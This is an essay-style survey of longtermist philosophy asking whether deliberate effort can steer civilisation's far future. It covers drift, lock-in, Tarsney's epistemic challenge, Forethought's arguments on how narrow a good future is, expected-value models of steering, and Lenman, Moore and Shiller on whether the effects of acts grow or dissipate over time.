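# Can deliberate effort reliably steer civilisation toward a good future?

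## What it means to steer a civilisation

Steering a civilisation means deliberately trying to make some of its possible long-run futures more likely than others. Framers of constitutions, revolutionaries and religious reformers have all tried it in some form. Whether it works matters a great deal to longtermists, a group of moral philosophers and their allies. They hold that in most of today's important choices, what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts might affect the world centuries or millions of years from now. If nobody can predictably influence that future for the better, longtermism gives very little guidance.

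Many people doubt that anyone can steer civilisation. *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), a sceptical essay, compares humanity to children on an amusement-park ride with an ornamental steering wheel. In 2014 the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds physics research, ran an essay contest on how humanity should steer the future. The contest drew 155 entries, according to the *Introduction* to its book (Aguirre, Foster and Merali, 2016), and one of the prize-winners was Robin Hanson's *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*.

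### Trajectories and what moves them

A trajectory is the path a civilisation takes over the long run, including how good or bad its lasting condition is. A century of fast technical progress that ends in extinction is one trajectory; a million years of modest life in harmony with nature is another. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a trajectory as a curve. Let v(t) be the value of humanity's condition at time t, and τ the moment when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is then the area under the curve:

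V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄τ,

where v̄ is the average value over the whole period. An act that alters the trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. The picture presupposes that value adds up across time, and some ethical theories deny this (a theory that cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, for instance). Ord also mentions an older picture, in which a trajectory is a path through a space whose dimensions are things like technological capacity, coordination and wisdom. It describes where a civilisation goes without grading it.

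In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. People who promote science and economic growth in general are rowing it faster towards wherever it is already heading, while people who steer try to reach a better destination. Karnofsky's most familiar example of steering is climate policy, which aims to avoid a particular outcome decades away. Steering can work by foresight, as when a captain plots a course around a reef, or by correction. A government that knows little about the next century but repeals each policy that turns out badly is also steering if its repeals make better futures more likely.

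Drift is change in civilisation's trajectory that nobody chose. It can come from accident, competition, selection or natural constraint. The spread of farming is an old and very large example, and Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* how competition probably drove it. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they replaced. Foragers never decided collectively to make this change, and they could not have done so with Stone Age means of communication.

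Lock-in occurs when some feature of civilisation becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives an extreme example in which institutions run by advanced AI pursue one fixed set of values for millions of years. Someone might cause lock-in deliberately, but drift can also lead to it if competition settles into an arrangement that nothing later disturbs.

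Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safety programme has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, a 5 per cent chance of accidentally causing 400 deaths, and an 85 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.10 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 400 = 80 lives saved, so on this measure the programme is worth having even though it will most likely achieve nothing. Much of the argument about the far future is about how much weight to give expected values when the probabilities are far smaller and the stakes far larger.

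### Three things called chance

When people say that chance rules history, they may have any of three things in mind.

Some events are random in themselves. On a common reading of quantum physics, nothing about the present determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so even a perfectly informed observer would know only the odds.

Many outcomes depend on tiny details rather than being random in that way. Weather is the standard example. A difference too small for any instrument to detect can grow over weeks and change where a storm occurs. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, raises the possibility that societies behave like this in the respects that matter for the far future. An act would then have enormous long-run effects, but nobody could tell in advance what they would be.

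Large forces that nobody chose, such as markets and arms races, need not be random or sensitive to small details. Farming would probably have spread in much the same way even if countless details had been different, and an observer who understood the competition between farming and foraging might have predicted it. The people living through it could not stop it, so it felt like fate. People often call such forces "chance", which is a little misleading and obscures the different remedies for randomness, sensitivity to detail and competition. Nothing removes true randomness, though people can hedge against it. Finer measurement helps somewhat when outcomes depend on small details, at least over short periods. Measurement does not help against an arms race unless the rivals can also reach an agreement and keep it.

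### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) places these unchosen forces in a very long history by asking which force would best explain what was happening at a given time. Ten billion years ago it was physics, as galaxies formed and supernovas made heavy elements. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was culture, as practices such as farming spread. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Evolution did not produce a species with culture in order to get life into space. Early culture developed with almost as little foresight, even though people could plan. For example, they made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria.

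People today can partly steer civilisation. They plan well on small and medium scales: they construct buildings, run vaccination campaigns, and have eradicated smallpox. But the present world does not look much like the one people in the 1870s hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D give three reasons: people understand little about how their actions affect the long run, most care more about the near term, and they coordinate badly even when they agree. All three are matters of degree. The framing of the US constitution, the campaign to abolish slavery, the rise of communism and the founding of the United Nations were efforts to shape the world on a large scale. Several partly succeeded, though the skill and number of their supporters do not seem to explain the results very well, and all had important consequences that nobody expected.

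Some of the forces that shape a civilisation began as choices and then became difficult to change, as laws, political institutions and corporations do. Others emerge from the interaction of many people without anyone choosing the result. For example, many individuals' taste for cheap meat has, through the market, produced factory farms that a lot of people find repugnant. Nature also sets limits, from the need to eat to the distance between planets.

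The essay calls a possible end to this condition the Choice Transition. It would occur when deliberate steering had enough influence to determine which new forces could arise, and so could keep its own position. A sufficiently powerful agent or coalition would also have to see far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces, care significantly about long-term consequences, and coordinate well enough to act on its conclusions. "Deliberate steering" is narrower here than steering in general because it requires enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact, so only correcting mistakes as they appear would not qualify.

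The definition doesn't require the transition to be good. An effective democratic world republic could bring it about, as could an immortal dictator or an AI system. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think some agent will very likely make the transition eventually, and suspect that AI could hasten it by improving foresight and coordination or by concentrating power. They also acknowledge that AI could hinder it, if competition between highly optimised systems left no room for any aim except efficiency and growth.

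Assadi's paper makes the coordination condition more concrete. It calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition takes it in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and finds three things that could prevent one. A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Rival powers could reach the same result by strong agreements among themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If nothing else would do the job, then anyone can work out a minimum probability that humanity will fail to choose its future. Somebody who gives world government an even chance, strong agreements an even chance if there is no world government, and defensive advantage an even chance if there is neither, has to accept at least ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. (The halves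 are only for illustration; Assadi does not argue for particular figures.)

A reader who commented on *The Choice Transition* thought that even this understated the difficulty. The reader argued that evolution, culture and markets are all roughly forms of Darwinian competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling all competition, along every dimension, forever, including competition among ideas inside the steering body itself. That seems to overstate the essay's requirement, which is only that those who steer control the forces able to displace them. Businesses can compete within rules that somebody chose for a purpose, and Assadi does not count such competition as drift. But the objection has force against the claim that steering could last forever. The account of past forces is easy to accept in outline, whereas the claim that one further force might hold its place permanently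 rests on the judgement of Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D about a situation with no precedent. People living now also face a more modest question, since steering might do some good long before it became the dominant force, or even if it never did.

### Lacking the power, or lacking the knowledge

Tarsney divides doubts about influencing the far future into two challenges. The control challenge is that nothing people can do would substantially improve the far future, even with the best possible information. The epistemic challenge is that some actions may well do so, but people cannot tell them from actions that would do nothing or make things worse.

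Tarsney uses two kinds of probability. Objective chances are the odds as they really are. Epistemic probabilities are the odds that a person's evidence supports, given their limited ability to reason from it. The same act can have a different expected value under each. Suppose a gambler can bet one pound at even odds on a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten, but doesn't know which side. By the objective chances, betting on the likelier side has an expected value of 90p − 10p = 80p. By the gambler's evidence, a bet on either side has an expected value of zero. The control challenge claims that in most choices no available act substantially raises the expected value of the far future by the objective chances. The epistemic challenge claims that even if some acts do, none substantially raises it by the epistemic probabilities, just as neither bet has a positive expected value on the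 gambler's evidence.

Either challenge can apply to a plan at several points. Tarsney concentrates on plans that try to put the world into a better state that lasts, and the value of such a plan depends on four factors. Take a campaign for an independent judiciary. The new state has to be significantly better than the old one (importance), and the campaign has to make it significantly more likely (tractability). Once in place, the independent courts have to survive (persistence). Finally, the country has to be one that would have lacked such courts for a long time without the campaign (which Tarsney calls complement persistence). If it would have acquired them twenty years later anyway, the campaign gained only those twenty years.

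Tarsney thinks the epistemic challenge is the more serious of the two, and supports this with a thought experiment. An ordinary person with perfect knowledge of the objective chances could write a book of exact instructions for the key people and institutions of the day. The writer could include so many new theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true that those people would believe the book and follow its advice. Someone with no special power except knowledge could therefore transform the far future, so what the rest of us lack must be knowledge.

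*How can we influence the long-term future?*, an essay on reducing future suffering, gives the example of an altruist in 1700 who somehow knew that the industrial revolution was coming but would still have struggled to find a way to change its result. The example fits the epistemic challenge, though it seems at first to show foresight without control. The altruist knows only where events are heading, while Tarsney's author knows much more, including what would follow from every course of action open to them. The example is also a warning to forecasters that they can predict an event correctly without knowing how to change its outcome.

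The thought experiment relies on modern conditions such as printing presses, global communications and powerful institutions. A forager ten thousand years ago with the same perfect knowledge would have had no way to reach, let alone bind, the scattered bands whose cooperation mattered. For most of human history, then, the control challenge may have been right. Tarsney makes the claim only about people alive today and adds that it makes little practical difference, since people must choose on the evidence they have either way. But the distinction does affect what to do about the problem. Research into the long-term effects of present acts could be very valuable if the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but if it is a lack of control, that research would mostly explain why nothing can be done.

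### What "reliably" could mean

In the strictest sense, steering is reliable only if it is certain to succeed. No serious party to the dispute claims such certainty, and true randomness would make it impossible even for Tarsney's perfectly informed author.

A much weaker sense requires only that deliberate effort give better odds of a good future than doing nothing would. Even Hanson seems to grant something like this. He pictures a person clinging to a log in a fast river at night, who can't choose the river or reach most places in it, but can still look out for rocks and swim a little to one side. This sense is too easy to satisfy, because even an improvement of one part in a trillion would count.

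The sense between these two matters most to anyone deciding how to use their money or career. In this sense, steering means improving the odds of a good future by enough to be worth acting on. How much is enough depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Tarsney's benchmark is a $1 million grant to public health in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved and 30 years of healthy life per person, it buys roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. A grant meant to improve the far future is a better use of the money only if its expected value is higher than that.

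When the stakes are astronomically large, an act can pass even this test on a minuscule probability of making a difference, and Tarsney finds that on some plausible views of the world the case for longtermism does depend on such probabilities. A plan that is almost certain to change nothing might then have the highest expected value of any plan available, yet hardly anyone would call it reliable in the ordinary sense. That is a reason to ask separately whether deliberate effort improves the odds at all, by how much, and whether the improvement is large enough to act on only because the stakes are so large.

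The answers depend on several requirements.

- There has to be a target, and aiming at it has to make it more likely.
- The effects of the effort have to last into the far future instead of fading on the way.
- The side effects, including harmful ones, have to be the kind of thing people can weigh before they act.
- People need either enough foresight to choose well in advance or the ability to notice and correct their mistakes in time.
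- They need some control over which technologies arise and in what order, since new technology so often changes what a civilisation can do.

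## Why aiming at a good future can raise its probability

The basic argument for steering is that if only a few of the possible futures are very good, a process that ignores how good they are will rarely reach one, while a process that looks for them may. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of a series by the philosopher William MacAskill and others at the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for designs that would fly. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for an animal with working wings, but flight evolved more than once because it helped animals to reproduce.

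Evolved wings show that a process can hit a narrow target without anybody aiming at it, as long as something rewards getting closer. It is hard to think of anything that similarly rewards a whole civilisation for being good. Competition often rewards something else, as it did when farming spread and left people hungrier and sicker. Aeroplanes are a better comparison for deliberate steering, but they make it look easier than it is, because their designers agreed on what counted as flying and could build another plane when one crashed.

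*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the ship's navigation works and points the right way, and if the crew can send out small boats so that not everyone has to get there. The size of the island stands for how many futures count as very good. Navigation stands for whether people work out what is good and care about it. The boats stand for the possibility that a few such people would be enough if they could reach an agreement with everyone else.

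They measure how good a future is by comparing it with gambles. Extinction with no worthwhile successor has a value of 0. The "best feasible future", which is about as good as the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go, has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, which means it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "eutopia" has a value of at least 0.9.

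### A model of steering

A small model helps to separate the parts of the argument. Its numbers are only for illustration. Let b be the chance of a good outcome without steering, q the chance that an attempt to steer takes hold, and a the chance of a good outcome if it does. If the attempt fails to take hold, the chance stays at b. Then

P(good) = (1 − q)b + qa = b + q(a − b),

so steering adds q(a − b). With b = 0.05, q = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the chance of a good outcome rises from 5 to 14 per cent. If a is below b, steering lowers the chance. With a = 0.01, for example, it falls to 4.2 per cent.

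A narrow target makes b small, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't raise a. A target that is hard to hit by accident may also be hard to hit on purpose, so people who want to steer toward it need separate evidence that they can.

They may also be confident and wrong about the destination. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 if they have the right destination and zero if they have the wrong one. Then a is half their chance of being right, and it exceeds the 5 per cent chance from drifting as long as they have a better than one in ten chance of being right. This threshold seems too low, since it favours steering even when people are probably wrong about where to go. It is low because the model counts all failures as equally bad, but a civilisation that heads confidently for the wrong place may end up much worse off than one that drifted.

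Now add a third kind of outcome, a terrible future, such as one that contains a vast amount of suffering. Suppose drift leads to a good future 5 per cent of the time, a terrible one 2 per cent of the time, and something middling otherwise. When steering takes hold, the chances are 50 per cent good and 20 per cent terrible. With q still at 0.2, the chance of a good future rises to 14 per cent as before, but the chance of a terrible one rises from 2 to 5.6 per cent. Count a good future as 1, a middling one as 0 and a terrible one as −d. Steering then changes the expected value by

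0.09 − 0.036d.

Steering produces a gain if the terrible future is less than two and a half times as bad as the good one is good, and a loss if it is worse. The chance of success is 14 per cent in both cases, so knowing it is not enough to decide whether to steer.

MacAskill (2025), in the collected series *Better Futures*, argues that committing to one vision of the future today would be a great mistake, because people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like and could choose the wrong one. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society could guide itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People today would then have less to get right, but someone would still have to work out later what a very good future is.

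### Whether the target is narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a good future is easy to miss, partly because people have so often lived with terrible wrongs. Since farming began, most people have belonged to societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and ranks fixed at birth. These practices came from moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and often even their victims did not see that they were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today are in a similar position. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

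Someone who doesn't care about chickens will probably have a different complaint about the world. On most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. A cosmopolitan will point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. These views cannot all be right, but on almost any of them the present world has lost much of its potential value, and in many cases most people have not noticed.

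Wealth and freedom might not be enough to secure a good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, at peace, on a restored Earth, with minimal suffering among animals and artificial beings. Even this society might miss most of the available value. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a society that stays around one star when it could have filled galaxies achieves almost nothing of what it could, though nobody living in it would notice anything missing. Another problem is that digital minds might come to outnumber humans. Owning them like software could be a grave wrong on a huge scale, but giving them the vote might soon let them control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Often no option is safe on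 every reasonable moral view.

A single flaw could do so much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their average. A future that scores 0.7 on each of five factors would then have a value of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, rather than 0.7. Moorhouse and MacAskill also let each of five factors take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The average product is then about 0.03, whereas a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

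This assumes the factors are independent, and they may not be. A wise and well-governed society might get most things right for the same reasons. If all five factors always had the same value, between 0 and 1, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent, even though no factor would have improved on average. So it may be better to improve whatever helps a society get things right in general than to perfect one factor at a time.

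Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on lock-in, objected in a comment on MacAskill and finm's (2025) summary of the argument, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's user name). If value depends on a great many factors, he argued, people who fix one will still get many others wrong, and the result will still be a failure. MacAskill replied that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. Both points hold if the factors are multiplied together. Raising one factor from 0.7 to 1 lifts the product of five from 0.17 to 0.24, but with 100 factors at 0.7 the product is below one part in a trillion before and after. Steering therefore helps most if the target is narrow enough for drift to miss it but wide enough that people aiming at it could hit it.

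Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and "fussy" if it counts very few. More exactly, a view is fussy if a future that is mostly great by its standards is very unlikely (say, below 1 per cent), assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes.

If value grows in proportion to resources, very few futures count as mostly great. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value. A society that used all the galaxies would also have to use them well, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that placing an upper limit on value usually doesn't make a mostly-great future easier to reach. If the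 limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on whether the view adds up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each. If it does, putting one part in 10²² of resources to bad uses can be enough to rule out a mostly-great future.

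The easygoing view subtracts bads from goods, then caps the result at a low level. One objection is that, on this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness is about as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it a mostly-great future.

There is still a good case for a wide target. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. On a view that makes value proportional to resources, even a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future is better than the guarantee, and many people will take that as a reason to reject the view. One reader proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, which avoids the problem with the single star. MacAskill agreed that it does,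 but thought the proposal had other problems, including that it would probably make near-term human extinction look very attractive. He and Moorhouse also consider only views that can rank every pair of gambles and obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and many people's moral views don't meet those conditions. Their case for a narrow target is strong for people who think value keeps growing with scale, but considerably weaker for everyone else.

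For the second kind of person, steering could be a mistake. If common-sense utopias are mostly great and likely to happen anyway, b might be 0.6. With a = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the steering that raised the chance of a good outcome from 5 to 14 per cent would then lower it from 60 to 58 per cent.

Views of value also determine how much risk of a terrible future is acceptable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

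- A safety-focused option with a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- An upside-focused option with a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

They also suggest illustrative values for three versions of utilitarianism. If eutopia counts as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, those values give the following totals.

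| View of value | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | about −999 |

The upside-focused option is fourteen times as likely to reach eutopia, but two of the three views count against it, one of them very strongly. Someone unsure which view is right has to decide how to weigh them against each other, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the choice of weighting method can change which option comes out ahead. One plausible-looking method rates the upside-focused option far worse than extinction, while another favours it by a wide margin.

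### How people might find a narrow target

Broad agreement would help most. If most people with power worked out what was good and wanted to bring it about, a narrow target would matter much less. Forethought doubts that they will. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everybody has plenty of them. An advanced society could design lives for the greatest bliss or for the greatest satisfaction of people's wishes, and these two kinds of life might have little in common. Differences in values that matter little today could then lead people to want very different futures.

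Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, offers some hope. But people today judge that progress by values that came from it, and much of it happened because the victims could organise and protest, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do. AI advisers might correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, though politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and other people may do the same. Greater wealth might make people more generous as they run out of things to buy for themselves, but there is little sign of this so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

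Forethought also argues that agreement is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, nothing makes people with different starting points converge on exactly the same view, and hitting a narrow target requires near-exact agreement.

Forethought finds partial agreement combined with trade more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want the greatest total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. Because the majority cares little about distant galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority were quite small. The bargain fails if both sides want as many resources as possible but for different uses. It also fails if a handful of people hold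 all the power and none of them has the right aims, or if a majority bans the things a minority values most.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Alice doesn't care about animals, but she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over some of his resources. Bob is then worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose that suffering counts a hundred times as much as the happiness the same resources could produce. Using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would then cancel the good done with the other 99 per cent. People with the right aims may be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they have to people who are more willing. Forethought is not sure that a legal system able to prevent such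 threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides. Researchers have published little about these threats, partly for fear of encouraging them.

Trade matters so much because people are already working towards conflicting futures. In an online *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes one group who think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values and another who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should come afterwards. Each side makes the other less likely to succeed, and if neither prevails, civilisation may drift despite both sides' efforts.

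Someone who expects no agreement might decide to gather as much personal power as possible. Forethought uses a calculation to argue that this is a poor plan for an ordinary person. In its example, someone who begins with a billionth of all power and multiplies it by a hundred over a lifetime raises the value of the future, by their own standards, by about a millionth of what total control would achieve. If broad agreement is possible, the future is already worth much more, and a life spent making it safer or better could plausibly add more than a millionth. The calculation depends on a guess about what one life can achieve, and it is much less reassuring about people who begin with a large share of power.

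Finally, a good future might be a by-product of other motives. Sailors who care only about their wages will still reach the island if the owner pays them to go there. Few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet trade among people who wanted money for themselves did much to enrich it. Forethought thinks the analogy fails when the target is narrow. Self-interest gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants with a poor quality of life. People also produce less of something when they value it only as a means than when they value it for its own sake. Someone who wants to own as many books as possible will have far more than someone who wants to be well read. Other motives could therefore produce a future that is very good in absolute terms but still far short of mostly great.

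In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised that estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about agreement and trade. Both figures are personal judgements and averages over many possible futures, not chances of reaching a mostly-great one. They suggest that agreement and trade could help a good deal and still leave most of the possible value unrealised. Moorhouse adds in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak, since its joys would be real and it could be far better than today's world.

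### Survival and flourishing

If most futures fall so far short, improving them may matter more than ensuring there is one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S ("surviving") is the chance that civilisation gets through this century without a near-total loss of value. F ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if it does.

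MacAskill gives an example in which the chance of survival (S) is 80 per cent and the expected value of the future given survival (F) is 10 per cent of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible given survival would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. The ratio is very sensitive to the starting figures. If S is 65 per cent and F is 50 per cent, which MacAskill and Trammell also consider reasonable, it is less than 2.

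They add that a world which needs rescuing is probably in bad shape in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F then averages 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred, the chance that the world is badly run is 95 per cent. F then averages only 1.9 per cent, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the 10 per cent average suggested.

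The comparison so far covers only the sizes of the two problems. Nobody can solve either one completely, and the 72 points don't measure how much of the gain anyone could achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. If their case fails, they think tractability is probably the reason. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, but deciding what rights digital minds should have, or who may claim other star systems, requires persuading governments and sometimes acting against the interests of people alive now. But they also note that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical after years of research and institution-building.

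Davidmanheim (2025) is more pessimistic in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, arguing that people know the likely causes of extinction and some ways to reduce them, whereas the futures in which humanity survives are open-ended and poorly understood. An intervention might help in some of those futures and do harm in many others, and nobody knows how likely each one is. A commenter replied that the two kinds of work are harder to separate than this suggests, because making AI systems pursue the right goals and governing them well could both prevent disaster and improve what follows. If that is right, some of the most tractable work on flourishing may be work that people already do to improve survival, and the 36-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to dividing effort between the two.

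## Whether the effects of an act grow or fade over time

An act can improve the far future only if its effects last that long. Some philosophers think that even a trivial act changes the whole later course of history, in ways nobody could predict. Others think the effects of ordinary acts shrink until they no longer matter. Both views look discouraging for people who want to steer civilisation, since the long-term effects of their efforts would be either unpredictable or negligible.

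### How a small act changes who is born

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman made a well-known case that the effects of an act grow over time. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims are also, in a sense, victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

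Angie is not unusual. Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, or roughly 10³⁰. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people fill many places each. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler, so almost any bandit who spared a young villager could have been in Richard's position.

The argument behind the story goes like this:

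1. Some acts change who is born. Shiller treats a person's identity as a matter of parents and DNA, so a different person is born if different people have children together, or if a different sperm meets the egg. Philosophers call acts with this result "identity-affecting".
2. The change multiplies. If people have two children each on average, one changed birth leads to two in the next generation, then four, and to about a million after twenty generations. Eventually the family lines overlap so much that nearly everyone alive is somebody who would not otherwise have existed.
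3. Most acts do this indirectly. Someone's choice of cereal changes what a roommate has for breakfast and then plans for dinner, and a couple they know goes to bed a little later.
4. Different people make a different history.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives a gentler example of the third step. On her way home from work she stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, so they delay some people by a few seconds and let others past sooner, and those people affect others in turn. Some of the people affected would have conceived a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which sperm reaches the egg. Greaves's help is then among the causes of everything done by the child who is born instead, and of everything that follows from it. Much of that will matter more than whether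 the old lady got help.

The fourth step is easier to doubt. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) raise the possibility that Hitler's birth wasn't necessary for the Holocaust. If large forces would have produced something similar without him, history could go much the same way with completely different people. The notes also consider whether the chain between Richard and the Holocaust breaks at Hitler's voluntary choices, since people often stop tracing an effect back once they reach somebody else's voluntary choice. That may matter for blame, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an act makes a good future more likely, because an atrocity is just as bad whoever chose it.

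### Moore's ripples

G. E. Moore proposed in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that effects weaken with time. In a passage that Shiller and Greaves both quote, he suggests that an act first makes a prominent change in a narrow area, and later only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whatever the person did. Since most things of great importance are prominent changes, he thought the remote effects of two acts would probably be about equally good. Moore was cautious about this view, but the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later stated it with more confidence, comparing remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond.

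Greaves finds it implausible that an act's effects fade, because the act changes the identities of more people in each generation. Shiller adds that an event can result from many acts and still depend completely on each one. Any particular person, for example, exists only because thousands of earlier acts happened exactly as they did. Moore wrote when people knew much less about genetics, and may not have seen how this undermines his view that effects fade.

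### The people change but the odds may not

Shiller nevertheless thinks Moore's conclusion is roughly right. He accepts that small acts change who is born and what those people do, but denies that they noticeably change the probabilities of the broad outcomes people care about, such as a genocide occurring in a given century.

Suppose some events are random in themselves, as radioactive decay may be. Then Richard's mercy didn't settle that Hitler would be born two thousand years later. It left open an enormous number of futures, very few of which contained Hitler. The important comparison is between the probability of somebody like Hitler if Richard spares Angie and the probability if he kills her. Shiller compares Richard's choice to putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle. The starting position affects which card ends up on top, but it doesn't make any card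 more likely to be there.

Shiller measures such differences by the probability shift, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A fair coin gives heads and tails 50 per cent each. If a certain way of tossing gives heads 60 per cent and tails 40, the probability shift is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The size of the shift depends on how finely people divide up the outcomes. Moving some dust can greatly change the probabilities of exact arrangements of dust without affecting the probability of a genocide. If buying a certain cereal produced a shift of 0.02 between "genocide in the next century" and "no genocide", he would call its effects massive, but he would not if the shift were 10⁻²⁰.

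His argument has three premises:

- Large random samples tend to resemble the population they come from.
- The futures that a routine act leaves open are, for statistical purposes, like a random sample of all the futures that were open before.
- If chance events are common, each act leaves open a number of futures that is enormous compared with the number of broadly different kinds of future.

A person's choice between two routine acts very probably makes little difference to the proportions of possible futures that contain dictators, democracies or long periods of peace. Shiller calls this dissipation. The choice still changes which people live and which events happen, but it barely changes how likely each broad kind of future is.

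The first premise is ordinary statistics. Shiller supports the third with a rough count. If every second of an eighty-year life is rated on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000, the total can take about 10¹³ values. The total for a quintillion such lives can take about 10³¹. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so if each order leads to a different future, one shuffle makes possible around 10³⁶ futures for every possible total. Random samples of that size are extremely accurate. If half of all open futures had some feature, the share with that feature in a random sample of 10³⁶ would typically be within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of one half.

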